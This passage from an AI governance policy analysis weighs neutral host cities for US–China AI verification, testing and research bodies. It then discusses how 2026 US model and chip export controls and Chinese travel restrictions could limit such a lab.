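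A verification body also needs both powers, because neither would accept limits on its own data centers for long if nobody was checking the other's. Vienna has the most relevant staff and experience, and it would be the first choice if Austria passed its espionage bill and the body kept model weights elsewhere. Geneva would be a good second choice, especially if China worried about EU sanctions. Even if the chance of both powers joining halved at each site, the neutral city would still lead by 23.4 to 13.5.

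The choice is closer for a testing center. National institutes already do useful tests without China, so a center that included only one of the two powers would have some value. A center that included both could produce results that neither side dismissed as the other's propaganda. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of it are often wrong, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. Shared tests could reduce that risk a little, though a government might not want its rival to know how strong its models were.

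Zurich and Singapore are the best candidates for a testing center. Singapore has more testing experience, but Zurich has an easier position on chips and more frontier researchers nearby. Zurich seems slightly better, but a promise from the leading companies to provide their models could easily reverse that.

Zurich is also the best neutral site for a research lab. Because companies have offices there, the lab might give up less talent than the example assumes. But if the founders thought China was unlikely to come anyway, they would probably do better to open near London or San Francisco and publish everything.

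### A neutral seat with research elsewhere

An organization could have its seat in Geneva and do its research near a larger talent cluster. Suppose this raised the value of the work to 90 if both powers joined and 45 if only one did, because the lab would lose only a little to travel and duplicated administration. Suppose the chance of neither joining stayed at 20%.

If the split reduced the chance of both countries joining from 40% to 30%, the expected value would be 49.5, well above the 42 for a lab entirely in the neutral city and just below the 50 for one entirely in the cluster. The split would still beat the all-neutral lab until the chance fell to about 13%. On these numbers, founders could accept a much lower chance of both countries joining in exchange for better research.

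If an AI body had its seat in Geneva but did its research elsewhere, how much neutrality it lost would depend on the country hosting the research. If the site were in California, Chinese researchers would need American visas, and American police could search the premises with a warrant unless a separate agreement prevented it. The Geneva seat would protect little more than the files and the governing council, and Beijing would probably treat the whole body as American.

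London would be less alarming. He Lifeng negotiated there in 2025, and the city has Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. But Britain is in NATO, Pax Silica and the safety-institute network, so Chinese officials would still have reason for caution. A seat in Geneva with a lab in Zurich would be almost as acceptable as Geneva alone, but it would add only Zurich's talent.

The two powers could also each host a research site, perhaps in San Francisco and Beijing, with the seat in a neutral city. Researchers could stay near their families and employers, and neither government would have to trust the other's visa office. Staff at the seat could give both sites the same problem and compare their answers. But Americans and Chinese would rarely work in the same room, and bringing researchers from rival powers together was much of the reason for the institute at Laxenburg. Each side would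 also need to check what the other had done, so the sites would have to exchange at least a few staff.

Splitting an organization between a neutral seat and other locations suits a verification body or a testing center better than a lab, because inspections and tests can take place at AI companies' own data centers and only the results need to reach the neutral seat.

### What no host can supply

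Both powers could join a lab and still withhold things it needs. Suppose the lab needs American models, American chips and Chinese permission for researchers to travel, and has an independent 80% chance of getting each. It would get all three only 51% of the time, which would cut a 40% chance of full participation to about 20%. That is close to the last row of the earlier table, where the cluster's lead grew. The real chances are unknown, but in 2026 the two governments restricted all three.

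#### American models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it said the known examples were minor and did not justify recalling the model.

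Late that month the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models.

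Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organizations then, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

A neutral host could not have preserved a lab's access to Anthropic's models. The order was addressed to Anthropic and restricted access by nationality, so a Chinese or Swiss researcher would have lost access in San Francisco as well as in Geneva. A lab could probably survive an 18-day interruption, but a longer one would ruin any experiment that relied on a single company's model.

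A staff of mixed nationalities would make such an order especially hard to follow. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, warns that a company may be exporting a controlled model whenever foreign staff use it, even indirectly through an internal tool that forwards their requests. At a joint lab, an American's AI agent might work on code that a Chinese colleague wrote and send the results to both. The founders should ask for a standing license that covers all staff, and keep open-weight models ready as a substitute.

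#### American chips

Under the American chip rules of November 16, 2026, a lab anywhere, not just in Singapore, might have to prove that it is not helping Chinese companies get around the ban on sales to China.

Accounts of the rule differ on which data centers it covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on data centers in countries under American arms embargoes. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes restrictions on overseas data centers that serve companies from those countries, which must now identify their end users. Tang quotes the Commerce Department as saying the aim is to stop remote access through "third countries", so a Swiss or Austrian data center could well be affected. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)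 adds that the rule concerns those providing "significant volumes" of computing, which might spare a small lab.

The rule also directs data centers to check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This could cause trouble for a lab designed to reassure Beijing, because an American official might say that a veto on the governing council gave China partial control of the lab. The founders would need a written answer on this from the Commerce Department before they settled the voting rules.

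Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the license requirement for Singapore if they meet reporting requirements. A lab there might therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American-owned data center than to buy chips. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two countries have also agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology.

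Chinese partners could not bring their own American chips without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that companies headquartered in China need one wherever their offices are, so a Chinese company's branch in Zurich would need one too.

American policy is also unsteady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licenses to sell certain chips to China easier to get by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Ten months later the bureau tightened the rules for third countries. A lab plans its computing several years ahead, so it would want its license to last at least as long as its equipment.

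Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department decides who gets chip licenses. ChinaTechNews reports that the administration is divided over chip sales and that Bessent challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting in November. Congress could also intervene. According to Tang, the House has passed a bill to control remote access to chips, and some senators want Congress to review licenses for sales to China. An exemption in American law would take longer to get than a promise from Bessent, but it would be much safer.

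#### Chinese permission to travel

China has tightened its own controls on who can leave the country. New rules that took effect on September 15, 2026, let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can also lose permission to leave. Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the offenses "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses the rules.

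A lab's Chinese staff would be particularly worried about the provision that people who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a travel ban of six months to three years, starting when they return to China. An engineer who had shared a method that Beijing later decided was restricted might go home for a holiday and be unable to return to the lab. Japan's Kyodo news agency, as relayed by the Thai site RYT9 (2026), reports that the rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. It is unclear whether an international lab would count as a foreign company.

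Bloomberg reported in September that China had already been restricting foreign travel by top staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Officials had recently told some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) notes that China had long imposed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies.

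These limits are not a complete ban, since staff from large Chinese technology companies contributed to the Singapore research agenda in May 2026, after the restrictions on private companies began. But approving a contribution to a document is much easier than letting an engineer move abroad with their family for two years.

Some companies avoid the problem by hiring people already outside China. A sales executive at the data company Bright Data told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave without telling the government, so those customers need a Singapore office with local employees. A lab could similarly recruit Chinese scientists in California or Zurich. They might be excellent, but Beijing would have little reason to trust their account of the lab's findings.

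Younger researchers may be easier to recruit. The Bloomberg report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A lab could hire people who have just finished their doctorates and do not yet know a company's secrets, but it would still need some senior Chinese staff for its findings to carry weight in Beijing.

Moscow gave the director at Laxenburg long lists of candidates, which suggests a workable compromise. China could submit similar lists for an AI lab and promise in advance that everyone on them could leave the country with their families, visit home and return to the lab. Beijing would have a say in who went, and the lab's director could still turn down anyone who was not good enough.
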